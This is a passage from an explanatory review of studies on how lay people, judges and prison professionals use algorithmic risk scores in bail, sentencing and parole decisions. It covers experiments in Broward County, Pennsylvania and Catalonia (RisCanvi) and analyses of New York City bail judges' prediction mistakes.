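The score improved the forecasts, raising the average reward from 0.72 to 0.75. It also made decisions depend more heavily on risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The chance of detention fell from roughly 28% to 22% for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and rose from roughly 70% to 79% for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Participants did not seem to notice the change, and those who saw the score expressed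 less support for basing decisions on risk.

Overall, participants with the score detained fewer people, and the detention rate fell slightly more for white defendants than for black ones. Green and Chen estimated through simulations that the change in how people weighed risk, by itself, reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for black defendants, which widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. This change also made the decisions match the real outcomes somewhat better. Whether it was an improvement depends on how much weight a court should give to risk, which measuring accuracy can't settle.

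The evidence for the change in weighing is indirect, because nobody knows how risky a defendant seemed to the particular person who decided his case. The score probably made people's impressions of risk more alike, since many people copy it. If so, the forecasters' average would be a better guide to how risky each decision-maker thought a defendant was, and decisions would appear to follow risk more closely even if people weighed it exactly as before. Green and Chen report that their data rule out another alternative, that the score only made people more confident in their estimates. The loan results are harder to explain without a change in weighing, because the score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants rejected about as many applications as before.

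### How far this applies to judges

The experiments are good evidence that lay people who have a reasonable score and the same facts will usually make the score worse by adjusting it. The result held in two separate samples and in every format Green and Chen used to present the score. But half of the participants in the 2019 experiment with 554 people finished all 25 forecasts and the surveys within 12 minutes. Judges have more experience and see more of the case, though real case files also contain distracting material that these profiles, like the Broward vignettes, left out.

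Judges may also pay less attention to a score. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. They also report that after Kentucky required courts to use a risk tool in 2011, the share of defendants released immediately without bail rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back, although the tool recommended such release for 90%. Some laboratory effects may still carry over to judges. In an experiment with 340 judges that Green and Chen cite, seeing a risk assessment made judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant in a simulated case and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one.

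A judge with useful private information could improve on the score by departing from it in the same ways. The laboratory ranking did not hold in the Dane County trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse.

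## Re-arrest predictions before and after seeing the score in Pennsylvania

In Green and Chen's first experiment, people's forecasts matched the score exactly about four times in ten. Some people had probably adopted the score, but others may have chosen the same number independently, especially since the scale had only eleven steps. To distinguish between these cases, researchers need to know what each person thought before seeing the score. Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton recorded this for *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They also asked every question both as a probability and as a yes or no, and how much people seemed to rely on the score differed greatly between the two.

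### The experiment

The profiles described people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, so the outcome to predict was re-arrest within three years of leaving prison or starting community supervision, rather than re-arrest before trial. The base rate was 42%. The researchers built their own tool, a regression fitted to 70% of 117,464 records. It used age, sex, race, the current charge and criminal history, and had an AUC of about 0.70, similar to that of COMPAS and the PSA. They included race because the models they tried without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to black offenders.

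The 531 participants came from Mechanical Turk. About 900 other people could not continue because they failed an attention check, a profile with the correct answer written into the text. Each participant judged 40 offenders from short paragraphs containing most of the facts the tool used. For each offender, participants gave the likelihood of re-arrest on a slider from 0% to 100%, then answered yes or no when asked whether the person was re-arrested.

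For the first 14 profiles, participants saw no score but learned the outcome after each answer. For the next 25, they saw the tool's probability but no outcomes. A randomly assigned group of 260 saw the score together with the profile. The other 271 answered both questions first, then saw the score next to their own answers and could revise them. Berger and colleagues later reused data from this second group. Everyone saw the score together with the fortieth profile.

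Participants earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $5. The bonus depended on correct yes-or-no answers for about half of the 25 profiles and on the Brier score for the rest. The instructions gave the base rate and explained that the tool had all the information participants had, and more.

### How far people moved

Researchers who study advice often measure its influence by how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first says 60%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 50% has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

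In the group that answered first, people gave the score an average weight of 37%, excluding cases where their first estimate was within five points of the score. The average distance between their estimates and the score fell from 18.8 to 13.3 percentage points. That weight is typical of how people respond to advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets and reports an average weight of 32% when the adviser's description suggests low quality, 37% when it is neutral and 48% when it suggests high quality.

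The average would also be 37% if 37% of people adopted the score outright and everyone else ignored it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated adopting advice, ignoring it and compromising in over 100,000 observations from 49 advice experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some experiments people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

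In Pennsylvania, 17 of the 271 participants always matched the score, 19 never revised an estimate, and 29 always averaged the score with their own estimate. The rest did none of these consistently. People gave the score more weight when it was higher than their own estimate (45%) than when it was lower (33%).

The yes-or-no answers changed much less. Participants revised 10.2% of them, and only about two thirds of those revisions were toward the tool's prediction, counting a score above 50% as a yes. Agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. Of the 303 changes from "no" to "yes", nearly half came after the participant saw a score lower than their own estimate, so some changes were probably second thoughts or carelessness. Participants reported revising about a third of their yes-or-no answers, about three times the actual rate.

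### Answering "yes" at 35%

Part of the reason is that many participants did not switch from "no" to "yes" at 50%, even though the bonus gave them reason to. Each question was worth up to 20 cents, so someone who believed the risk was 45% would earn an average of 11 cents by answering "no" and 9 cents by answering "yes". When participants gave a probability below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest 26% of the time. Between 40% and 49%, they did so 44% of the time. Only about a third of participants always answered consistently with a 50% cut-off, and most of the others had no fixed cut-off.

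Suppose a participant reads a profile, estimates a 45% chance of re-arrest and answers "yes". After the tool shows 20%, she lowers her estimate to 35% and answers "yes" again.

Her probability moved 40% of the way toward the risk score, which suggests that the score influenced her a good deal. If the true risk is 20%, her forecast also improved, because its expected Brier score fell from about 0.22 to 0.18. But her yes-or-no answer didn't change, and it disagreed with the tool both before and after she saw the score, so by that measure the score had no effect. A researcher who collected only her probabilities and converted them to yes-or-no answers at a 50% cutoff would instead conclude that she had answered "no" both times and agreed with the tool all along.

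Participants who had answered "no" switched to "yes" about half the time when the score was above 50%, but those who had answered "yes" switched to "no" only 15% of the time when it was below 50%. One reason is that the tool showed only a probability, so someone who would answer "yes" at a 40% risk had little reason to change that answer after seeing a score of 40%.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton suggest several reasons for the low cut-offs, including haste and trouble with probabilities. Participants may also have felt that missing a re-arrest was worse than wrongly predicting one, although the bonus treated the two errors alike. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If participants did see missing a re-arrest as worse, their yes-or-no answers reflect a value judgement as well as a prediction.

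The choice of question also affects comparisons between studies. Lin and colleagues converted probability estimates to yes-or-no predictions using a 50% cutoff. Doing the same with the Pennsylvania estimates gives a false positive rate of 41% and a false negative rate of 40%, compared with 49% and 32% for people's own yes-or-no answers. Overall accuracy is nearly the same, so the conversion mostly changes which errors people seem to make.

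### Accuracy before and after

The first two columns below cover the group that answered before seeing the score.

| Measure | Before the score | After the score | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 56.7% | 57.6% | 66.3% |
| AUC of the probabilities | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The small gain in correct answers could be due to chance, but the gain in AUC was statistically significant. We might expect this if people revised their probabilities toward a better forecast but kept most of their yes-or-no answers. Answering "no" every time would have been right 58% of the time, and participants did about as well as that even with the score.

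Participants were less accurate than the tool partly because they predicted re-arrest too often. Those who saw the score predicted it for 58% of offenders, about twice as many as the tool did. The researchers therefore also lowered the tool's cut-off until it predicted re-arrest as often as participants did. Its error rates at that cut-off imply an accuracy of about 63%, still five percentage points higher than the participants'. So roughly 40% of the gap in accuracy came from predicting re-arrest too often, and the rest came from participants being worse than the tool at telling which offenders would be re-arrested.

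On the 25 cases they each judged, 31% of participants did better than the tool. Luck could explain many of these results, since someone who is right 57.5% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 17 out of 25 right. As in Green and Chen's experiments, the participants had no private information.

The score influenced estimates about equally for black and white offenders, including when it was higher than people's own estimates, so one of Green and Chen's findings did not replicate. The final predictions still had a higher false positive rate for black offenders (61%) than for white offenders (47%), but this does not seem to be because people used the score differently for the two groups.

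### Yes-or-no advice in Broward County

The Pennsylvania participants might have changed more answers if the tool had given them a plain yes or no. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tested yes-or-no advice about 50 of the Broward defendants. Their 103 participants, most of whom reported having served on a jury, predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a statistical model's prediction, were told that the model was right 68% of the time, and answered again.

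The participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite as evidence that algorithmic advice has a modest effect in the laboratory. But only the 1,458 predictions that disagreed with the model could move toward its advice. Participants switched to the model's answer in 340 of these, or 23%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, well below the model's 68%. In Pennsylvania, the comparable switching rate was about 18%. The clearer form of advice may have helped a little here, though the cases and participants also differed.

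Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice predicting no re-arrest had more effect, because it changed 8.5% of predictions, compared with 5.7% for advice predicting re-arrest. Their counts can also be read differently, because participants disagreed much more often with predictions of no re-arrest and so had more answers to change. After the advice, disagreements with those predictions fell by 18%, from 1,149 to 939, while disagreements with predictions of re-arrest fell by 26%, from 309 to 229. By this measure, people were somewhat more willing to accept a prediction of re-arrest than one of no re-arrest, as in Pennsylvania.

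The researchers then tried to make people rely on the model more, with new groups of 20 participants. Neither telling them the outcome after every case nor paying them for correct predictions made a clear difference. Paying them to agree with the model roughly doubled the share of predictions they changed. Accuracy reached 64.5% when they faced a heavy penalty for wrongly departing from the model. Reluctance to follow the model therefore seems to have made these participants somewhat less accurate.

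### Seeing the score first

In Pennsylvania, the final estimates of people who saw the score at the start were 16.1 points away from it on average, compared with 13.3 points for people who answered before seeing it. If people anchor on a score, those who see it at the start should end up closer to it. A pilot with 50 people had also found that estimates were closer to the score when people answered first. Both groups' yes-or-no answers matched the tool equally often, and their accuracy was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.6%.

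Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton suggest that people who had already given their own prediction felt freer to accept the tool's, while the others wanted to show that they were not just copying it. A simpler explanation is the layout, in which people who answered first saw their own number beside the score and had to answer again, which encourages a compromise between the two.

The score somewhat influenced people who saw it at the start. Their estimates were 2.7 points closer to it than the first estimates of the other group, who had not yet seen it. Changing the score while keeping the case the same measures this influence more directly. Researchers did this with 40 Broward defendants, showing some participants COMPAS scores lowered by three points and others scores raised by three, within the limits of the scale. Participants' own risk ratings averaged 3.9 with the lowered scores and 6.0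 with the raised ones. The two sets of scores were at most six points apart, so participants' ratings moved by at least a third of the difference.

A false score can therefore change how risky a defendant seems, which matters when someone mistypes a criminal record and the court receives the wrong score. But the experiment does not show that people gave the score too much weight, because they had no reason to suspect it was false and it is sensible to move toward a credible forecast. When the same researchers tested genuine COMPAS scores, predictions were right 51.0% of the time with the score and 54.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

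The order of advice and judgement has mattered in other tasks. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the low influence Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found may be partly due to showing the advice late. The Pennsylvania results offer little support for this, because people did not follow the score more when they saw it earlier.

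Professionals may also respond differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings rarely changed it, and they agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Experts may be more attached to a first diagnosis than online workers are to a quick guess, and the median answer in the Pennsylvania experiment took ten seconds. Asking judges to predict first could therefore make them follow a score less, even though it made lay people's estimates follow the score more.

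### What counts as copying

We can group the yes-or-no results by whether people agreed with the tool before and after seeing its prediction. Each group's share follows from the published figures.

| Yes-or-no answer | Pennsylvania | Broward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool before and after | 58.5% | 70.7% |
| Changed to agree | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Changed to disagree | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Disagreed before and after | 31.3% | 21.7% |

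People's final answers matched the tool's predictions 65% of the time in Pennsylvania and 77% in Broward, but about nine tenths of that agreement existed before anyone saw the tool's prediction. Looking only at the final answers could therefore exaggerate how much people copy the tool. People and the tool were using much the same facts, and some of their answers would have matched by chance.

In the Pennsylvania data, people generally moved their probability estimates toward the score after seeing it, but usually by less than half the distance. Only 6% of participants consistently replaced their own estimate with the score, although doing so would have improved most people's predictions.

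Court records have the same problem. The override rate in Dane County, for example, does not show how many of the judge's decisions would have been the same without the recommendation. An override also does not prove that the judge ignored the score, since she may have lowered her estimate of the risk and still thought it too high for release.

Sentencing decisions can also depend on things other than risk. In the Pennsylvania records, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanors, although the two groups' re-arrest rates were 47% and 45%. A score could change a judge's view of the risk in such cases without changing the sentence.

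## Professionals and a prison risk tool in Catalonia

Nearly all the re-arrest predictions described so far came from lay people. Professionals might predict better, and might use a score differently. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, gave the same cases to online workers, data scientists and people with expertise in prisons, including staff who use the local risk tool in their jobs. Earlier research gave no strong reason to expect the experts to predict better. According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, the three recidivism studies that tracked accuracy in Grove and colleagues' review of 136 comparisons all found people and formulas about equally accurate.

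### RisCanvi

The tool is RisCanvi, Catalan for "risk change". In a preprint with the same title, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) called it "RiskEval" and left out the country, to hide their identity from reviewers. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). The tool informs decisions about parole, short leave from prison and transfers. One of the study's authors, the psychologist Antonio Andrés-Pueyo, helped create RisCanvi.

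The PSA uses only a defendant's age, charges and record, but RisCanvi's inputs include human judgements. Staff are supposed to interview each inmate every six months and fill in up to 43 items. Some items are facts, such as age at the first offence, while others are assessments, such as hostility or a lack of viable plans for the future. The program converts the items into a rating of low, medium or high risk for each of several outcomes, including self-harm, violence in prison and violent crime after release.

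About 100 staff members called validators then confirm or change the risk level. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Euronews (2024) describes an audit in which interviews with frontline staff showed confusion about how the final risk level is set.

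A 2014 official report found that RisCanvi had rated 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. Few people reoffended, so about 82% of the medium and high ratings were false positives. A prison department psychologist told AlgorithmWatch that an update had changed the cut-offs to reduce false positives. Singh and Castillo now list a high false negative rate among the tool's problems, along with a gap in false positives between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Another audit, *Informe Tiresias*, found more false positives among people who had committed property crimes.

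The experiment used only the part of RisCanvi that predicts violent reoffending. That part has 23 items, and in the original formula experts chose a whole-number weight for each. Portela and colleagues kept the items, added age, gender and nationality, and fitted a logistic regression to 597 cases. This machine-learning version had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the original.

The experts had treated alcohol dependence and a violent current offence as strong signs of risk, but the new regression weights for both were negative. That can happen by chance when a model has few cases and many overlapping items. As a result, a man's alcohol dependence could raise a psychologist's estimate of his risk but lower the model's.

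### The experiment

The crowd workers, 247 in the first round and 146 in the second, all lived in Catalonia. Of the 29 domain experts, 25 were professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department and four were criminology students. Of the 25 data scientists, 14 were students and 11 were professionals. The published version adds a third round of 148 crowd workers and another 14 justice department professionals.

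Participants practised on three cases and learned the outcomes, then judged 11 more without feedback. Each case was a list of the 23 items. To protect privacy, the researchers built the cases by mixing items from similar inmates. Three of the 11 cases counted as reoffenders.

Participants first gave their own estimate. Most then saw the algorithm's estimate beside it and could revise theirs. Some used a probability scale from 0% to 100%, and others a score from 0 to 10 that ranked the person against other inmates. Each crowd round had a control group that never saw the algorithm's estimate, but the experts had no control group.

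The outcome was a return to prison for a new violent crime within two years, but the first two crowd rounds and the original expert groups answered a question about arrest for any new crime. The third crowd round and the 14 additional professionals answered a corrected question. The mismatch probably affected the size of people's estimates more than their ranking of the cases.

### Accuracy with and without the algorithm

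The table gives the average AUC before and after participants saw the algorithm's estimate.

| Group | Never saw it | Probability scale | 0–10 scale | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, round 1 (247) | 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.61 | not used | 0.61 |
| Crowd, round 2 (146) | 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Crowd, round 3 (148) | 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Data science students (14) | – | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.75 |
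| Data science professionals (11) | – | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Criminology students (4) | – | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Justice professionals (25) | – | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Additional justice professionals (14) | – | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.75 |

Another group in round 1 saw the algorithm's estimate only as a risk category, and its AUC went from 0.60 to 0.62.

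Pairing each of the three reoffenders with each of the eight others gives 24 pairs to rank, and an AUC of 0.75 means ranking 18 of them correctly. On the probability scale, the original 25 justice professionals ranked an average of about 15 pairs correctly before they saw the algorithm's estimate and 18.5 afterwards. They therefore did worse than the algorithm before seeing its estimate and about as well afterwards. On the 0–10 scale, they improved much less and still did worse than the algorithm.

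Portela and colleagues conclude that the experts outperformed the crowd. For first predictions, this depends on which crowd workers are compared. On the probability scale, the original experts (data scientists and domain experts combined) did significantly better than the second-round workers who were about to see the algorithm's estimate, but not significantly better than the second-round control group. That group's AUC was 0.65, about the same as the justice professionals' 0.64. The researchers suggest that people who expected help put less effort into their first answers. But the control group had only 17 people, so its average is uncertain.

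The evidence is stronger for final predictions. After seeing the algorithm's estimate on the probability scale, the experts as a group did significantly better than both the control group and the crowd workers who had seen the same estimate. They also improved significantly. But these tests combined data science and justice professionals, so they don't isolate the value of experience with prisoners. The data science professionals' first predictions scored higher than the justice professionals' on both scales, and the researchers found no correlation between accuracy and skill with numbers.

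Domain experts changed their estimates in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for crowd workers and 13% for data scientists. Expertise seemed to make the veterinary radiologists cling to their first judgement, but the domain experts here revised theirs more often than the other groups did. Familiarity with RisCanvi may explain this, since some of them believed they were working with the real tool, despite instructions to the contrary.

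### What 11 cases can show

The researchers calculated that they would need 88 people per group to reliably detect a medium-sized difference. The probability scale was used by 36 of the original experts and six of the additional professionals, and the other scale by 18 and eight.

The additional professionals' results show how unstable the averages are. Their first predictions had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing and lower than the crowd control groups'. Portela and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the small sample, but the 0.77 that the first 25 professionals reached also comes from a small sample. If two thirds of those 25 used the probability scale, as in the full expert sample, the final AUC for both sets of professionals together was about 0.75, the same as the algorithm's. The improvement in AUC looks more dependable, since it was about 0.14 in one set and 0.15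 in the other.

Everyone also judged the same 11 cases, a problem that recruiting more professionals would not have solved. The significance tests indicate whether other participants would probably get similar results on those cases, not whether the results would hold for other prisoners. Between the first two rounds, the researchers replaced two cases because the set was unrepresentative, and the algorithm's AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.75, an increase as large as the professionals' whole improvement.

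Even the AUC of 0.75 is uncertain, because it may cover all 14 cases, including the three practice cases. The published version also has a table in which the algorithm flags one of three reoffenders and six of nine other people. Those figures are impossible with an AUC above 0.56, so the table probably contains a mistake.

The professionals' predictions look worse when measured by Brier score, where lower is better. Giving all 11 cases the same 27% risk would have scored 0.198. The first 25 professionals scored 0.236 on the probability scale before seeing the algorithm's estimate and 0.191 afterwards, only slightly better than the flat forecast. This may be partly because they were answering a question about a more common outcome.

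The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that professionals can benefit from a score, and almost none that they add information to it. Copying the algorithm would have given them an AUC of 0.75, and the first 25 exceeded that by only about half a pair out of 24. Castillo, one of the researchers, later wrote that the tool is "comparable in accuracy to human experts" (Castillo Ocaranza, 2024, in *Can We Predict Crime?*). In this experiment, the justice professionals' accuracy was closer to the tool's after they had seen the algorithm's estimate than before.

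### Why the professionals wanted to keep control

Portela and colleagues also held focus groups with 13 participants: three data scientists, four criminology students and six justice department staff, most of them psychologists. None of the professionals wanted a fully automated system. In the survey, 48% of domain experts preferred a system that suggests one risk level and lets the expert give a different one, and another 38% preferred one that offers several options for the expert to choose from. Most groups that saw the algorithm's estimates wanted less automation after the experiment, but the 14 additional professionals wanted slightly more.

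Staff objected that the tool's answer options of yes, maybe and no did not capture an inmate's real situation. They also said that colleagues fill in the items differently, some more punitively and others with more emphasis on rehabilitation. They wanted teams of experienced evaluators to check one another's work. Participants also worried that the algorithm would reproduce old prejudices and that relying on it too much would weaken professional responsibility. The psychologists feared that judges would disregard their reports and follow the score.

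Domain experts still thought the algorithm could help train new case workers to write evaluations. Participants also valued it for making assessments more consistent and for checking their own view of a difficult case. Many said they had rushed through the first few cases but slowed down when the algorithm's estimate was far from theirs. These modest uses fit the results, since professionals improved when they could compare their estimate with the algorithm's.

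The discussions also showed that people interpret the same number differently. Domain experts considered a risk above 30% high, while some data scientists did not consider even 50% high.

### Expertise and the written summary

In their normal work, these professionals talk to inmates and can follow the same person for years, but in the experiment they received a list of items that other staff had already filled in. Much of their skill may lie in gathering that information, for instance judging whether an inmate's plans for release are realistic. The experiment tested only how well they combined the answers, which is the part of the job that formulas do well.

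The domain experts gave more importance than the other groups to factors that can change, such as a poor response to psychological treatment, while data scientists and crowd workers more often chose fixed facts such as a history of violence. A psychologist who has watched someone in treatment might know much more about their response than a "yes" or "maybe" conveys. But the experts in this study could not ask for more detail, and each case combined several inmates rather than describing a real person, so they could not discover a "broken leg" of the kind Meehl described.

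Some of what staff know is already in the score. Staff in the focus groups said they sometimes offset a high answer on one item with a lower answer on another, so that the final score matches the risk they consider appropriate. The 95% agreement between validators and the algorithm may therefore partly reflect judgments that staff had already built into the score. This also makes it hard to measure how much information staff add, because their insight could improve the score without appearing as an override. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking staff for their own estimate before they fill in the items.

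Singh and Castillo found that most inmates' records have gaps of more than six months between evaluations. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

So the experiment probably underestimates what a prison psychologist can contribute about an inmate she knows well. It may be a fairer test for bail judges, because they have usually never treated or interviewed the defendant and, in places like the four Utah counties, they decide from a short file.

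## Bail judges compared with algorithms in two American cities

Bail judges decide about real people and may know things about them that no vignette contains. Their decisions are harder to evaluate than answers in an experiment because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Economists have partly solved this problem by studying courts that assign cases to judges almost at random.

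### Strict and lenient judges in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City's bail judges with a machine-learning model. The data cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, including 758,027 cases in which judges made a release decision. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted whether a defendant would miss court, the risk New York judges are meant to consider, so "crime" in the study's best-known figures means a missed court date.

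Whether a New York defendant gets a strict or lenient judge depends mostly on who is working that shift. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reused the data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and checked that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants within the same courtroom, shift and month.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 130 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 90 miss court, so she prevents 40 missed court dates by jailing 200 more people. Now suppose we use the model to pick 200 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. We know what all 900 did, so we can count how many of those 200 missed court. If 70 did, jailing them would have prevented 70 missed court dates with the same number of extra detentions. But we can't learn anything this way about the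 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a citywide policy in which the model ranks all defendants and the court jails the riskiest. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or detention fell by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. In Rambachan and Ludwig's sample from the same data, judges released 72% of defendants, and 15.1% of those released missed court. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is 280 in jail and about 109 who miss court. The largest simulated gain would be about 27 fewer people missing court, or about 117 fewer people in jail.

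The simulation depends on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If a judge jailed a man because he said he was leaving the state, she was probably right, but a model given only his record would rate him as an ordinary risk. The estimated gains will be too high if judges often had such reasons.

### A model of the judges

To find out whether judges had useful private information, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to use the recorded facts to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing the defendants whom this model predicted judges were most likely to release gave better results than the judges' own decisions.

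A model trained only to imitate judges can make better decisions than they do because it applies their habits in the same way every time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a judge's prediction as depending on the recorded facts, private information (such as remorse or a gang tattoo) and noise (such as the effect of fatigue). A model of the judge keeps her usual response to the recorded facts and removes both the private information and the noise. If private information mattered more than noise, removing both would make the decisions worse. In New York it made them better, and Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that "the costs of inconsistency outweigh the gains from private information".

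The judges may still have had private information. Suppose a judge normally releases people with a 10% risk of missing court and jails people with a 50% risk, but makes 40 exchanges, each time releasing someone she would normally jail and jailing someone she would normally release. In ten of the exchanges, she knows that the person she releases has a true risk of only 10% and the person she jails has a true risk of 40%, so these exchanges prevent about three missed court dates. The other 30 exchanges are whims, and each one raises the expected number of missed court dates by 0.4, or 12 in total. Overall, the 40 exchanges add about nine missed court dates. A model that imitated her usual decisions would therefore do better than she does, even though a quarter of her departures from them were well founded.

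Judges may also have aims that make them look inconsistent. A judge who jails a low-risk man because he is accused of a serious assault may be acting on a principle, but her decision would look like a bad prediction in a study that measures only missed court dates.

### Mistakes that private information cannot explain

Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) sets out a test that allows for private information and, to some extent, for other aims. He and Jens Ludwig, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, applied it to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 in total.

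Suppose a judge accurately predicts each defendant's chance of missing court from everything she knows, and jails anyone whose chance is above 30%. However much private information she has, if we group defendants by their records, at most 30% of the people she releases from each group should miss court, and at least 30% of the people she jails from each group would have missed court if released. So if 40% of the people she releases from a high-risk group miss court, and at most 25% of the people she jails from a low-risk group would have, her decisions do not fit any cut-off.

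The 25% limit can come from the decisions of more lenient judges. Suppose the most lenient judges release 95% of the low-risk group, and 4% of the whole group are released and then miss court. Even if everyone in the remaining 5% would have missed court, the total could not exceed 9%. Our judge releases only 80% of the group, and again 4% of the whole group are released and then miss court. That leaves at most 5% of the group who are in jail and would have missed court. Since she jailed 20% of the group, at most 25% of the people she jailed would have missed court.

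The test lets a judge use different cut-offs for defendants who differ in certain recorded traits. Rambachan and Ludwig tried four versions: a single cut-off for everyone, and cut-offs that depend on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge is a felony. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that between 20% and 32% of the judges failed, or five to eight of the 25. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the same minimum of 20% from Rambachan's article. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted re-arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed.

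These are minimum figures because the test detects only decisions that no private information could justify, so a judge can make many mistakes and still pass.

The judges who failed treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. Their clearest violations all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, usually black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle of the risk range, every judge passed. A score would therefore probably help these judges most with defendants whose records are unusually good or bad.

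The test can still be unfair to a judge who cares about something missing from the data. For example, single parents may be more likely to miss court because of childcare, and a judge may think it worse to jail a parent. If the judge releases single parents knowing the risk, the test could wrongly count this as bad prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this limitation and note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

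In a simulation, a statistical rule replaced the judges who made clear prediction mistakes. The rule did better than the judges for most of the weights placed on needless detention, but for some it did no better or did worse. So the case for replacing even these judges depends partly on how bad we think it is to jail someone who would have come back to court.

### Judges who could override a score

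The New York comparisons use an algorithm that researchers built after the judges had made their decisions. But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies a court where judges saw a real tool's scores and recommendation and could override them. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main results as the published abstract. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

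The city developed its own tool, which produces the same two 1-to-6 scores as the PSA and recommends detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6. The judge receives these scores in a report that also includes information the tool doesn't use, such as the defendant's race, gender and address and a detailed description of the charges. In about one case in ten, a pretrial officer adds a warning, for example that the defendant is a threat to a victim.

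Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing is held by video, generally lasts less than five minutes, and almost never includes a prosecutor. So most of the private information these judges have is on paper, as in the Utah counties.

The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

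### Comparing at a fixed release rate

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A lenient judge will usually see more of it than a strict one, even if both predict equally well, because she releases more people, including riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The measure is M − A, where M is the share of a judge's released defendants who commit misconduct, and A is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive number means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

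Suppose the tool recommends releasing 80% of defendants and a judge prefers to release 90%. If she ranks defendants by risk as the tool does, she will release everyone the tool would release, plus the next-safest 10%. She has overridden many recommendations, but an algorithm releasing 90% would choose exactly the same people, so M − A is zero. If she instead releases some high scorers and jails some low scorers, she and the algorithm release different people, and M − A shows whose choices were better.

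Suppose a judge sees 1,250 defendants and releases 1,000, of whom 184 commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 1,000, of whom 160 would have committed misconduct. M is 18.4%, A is 16.0%, and the difference is 2.4 percentage points.

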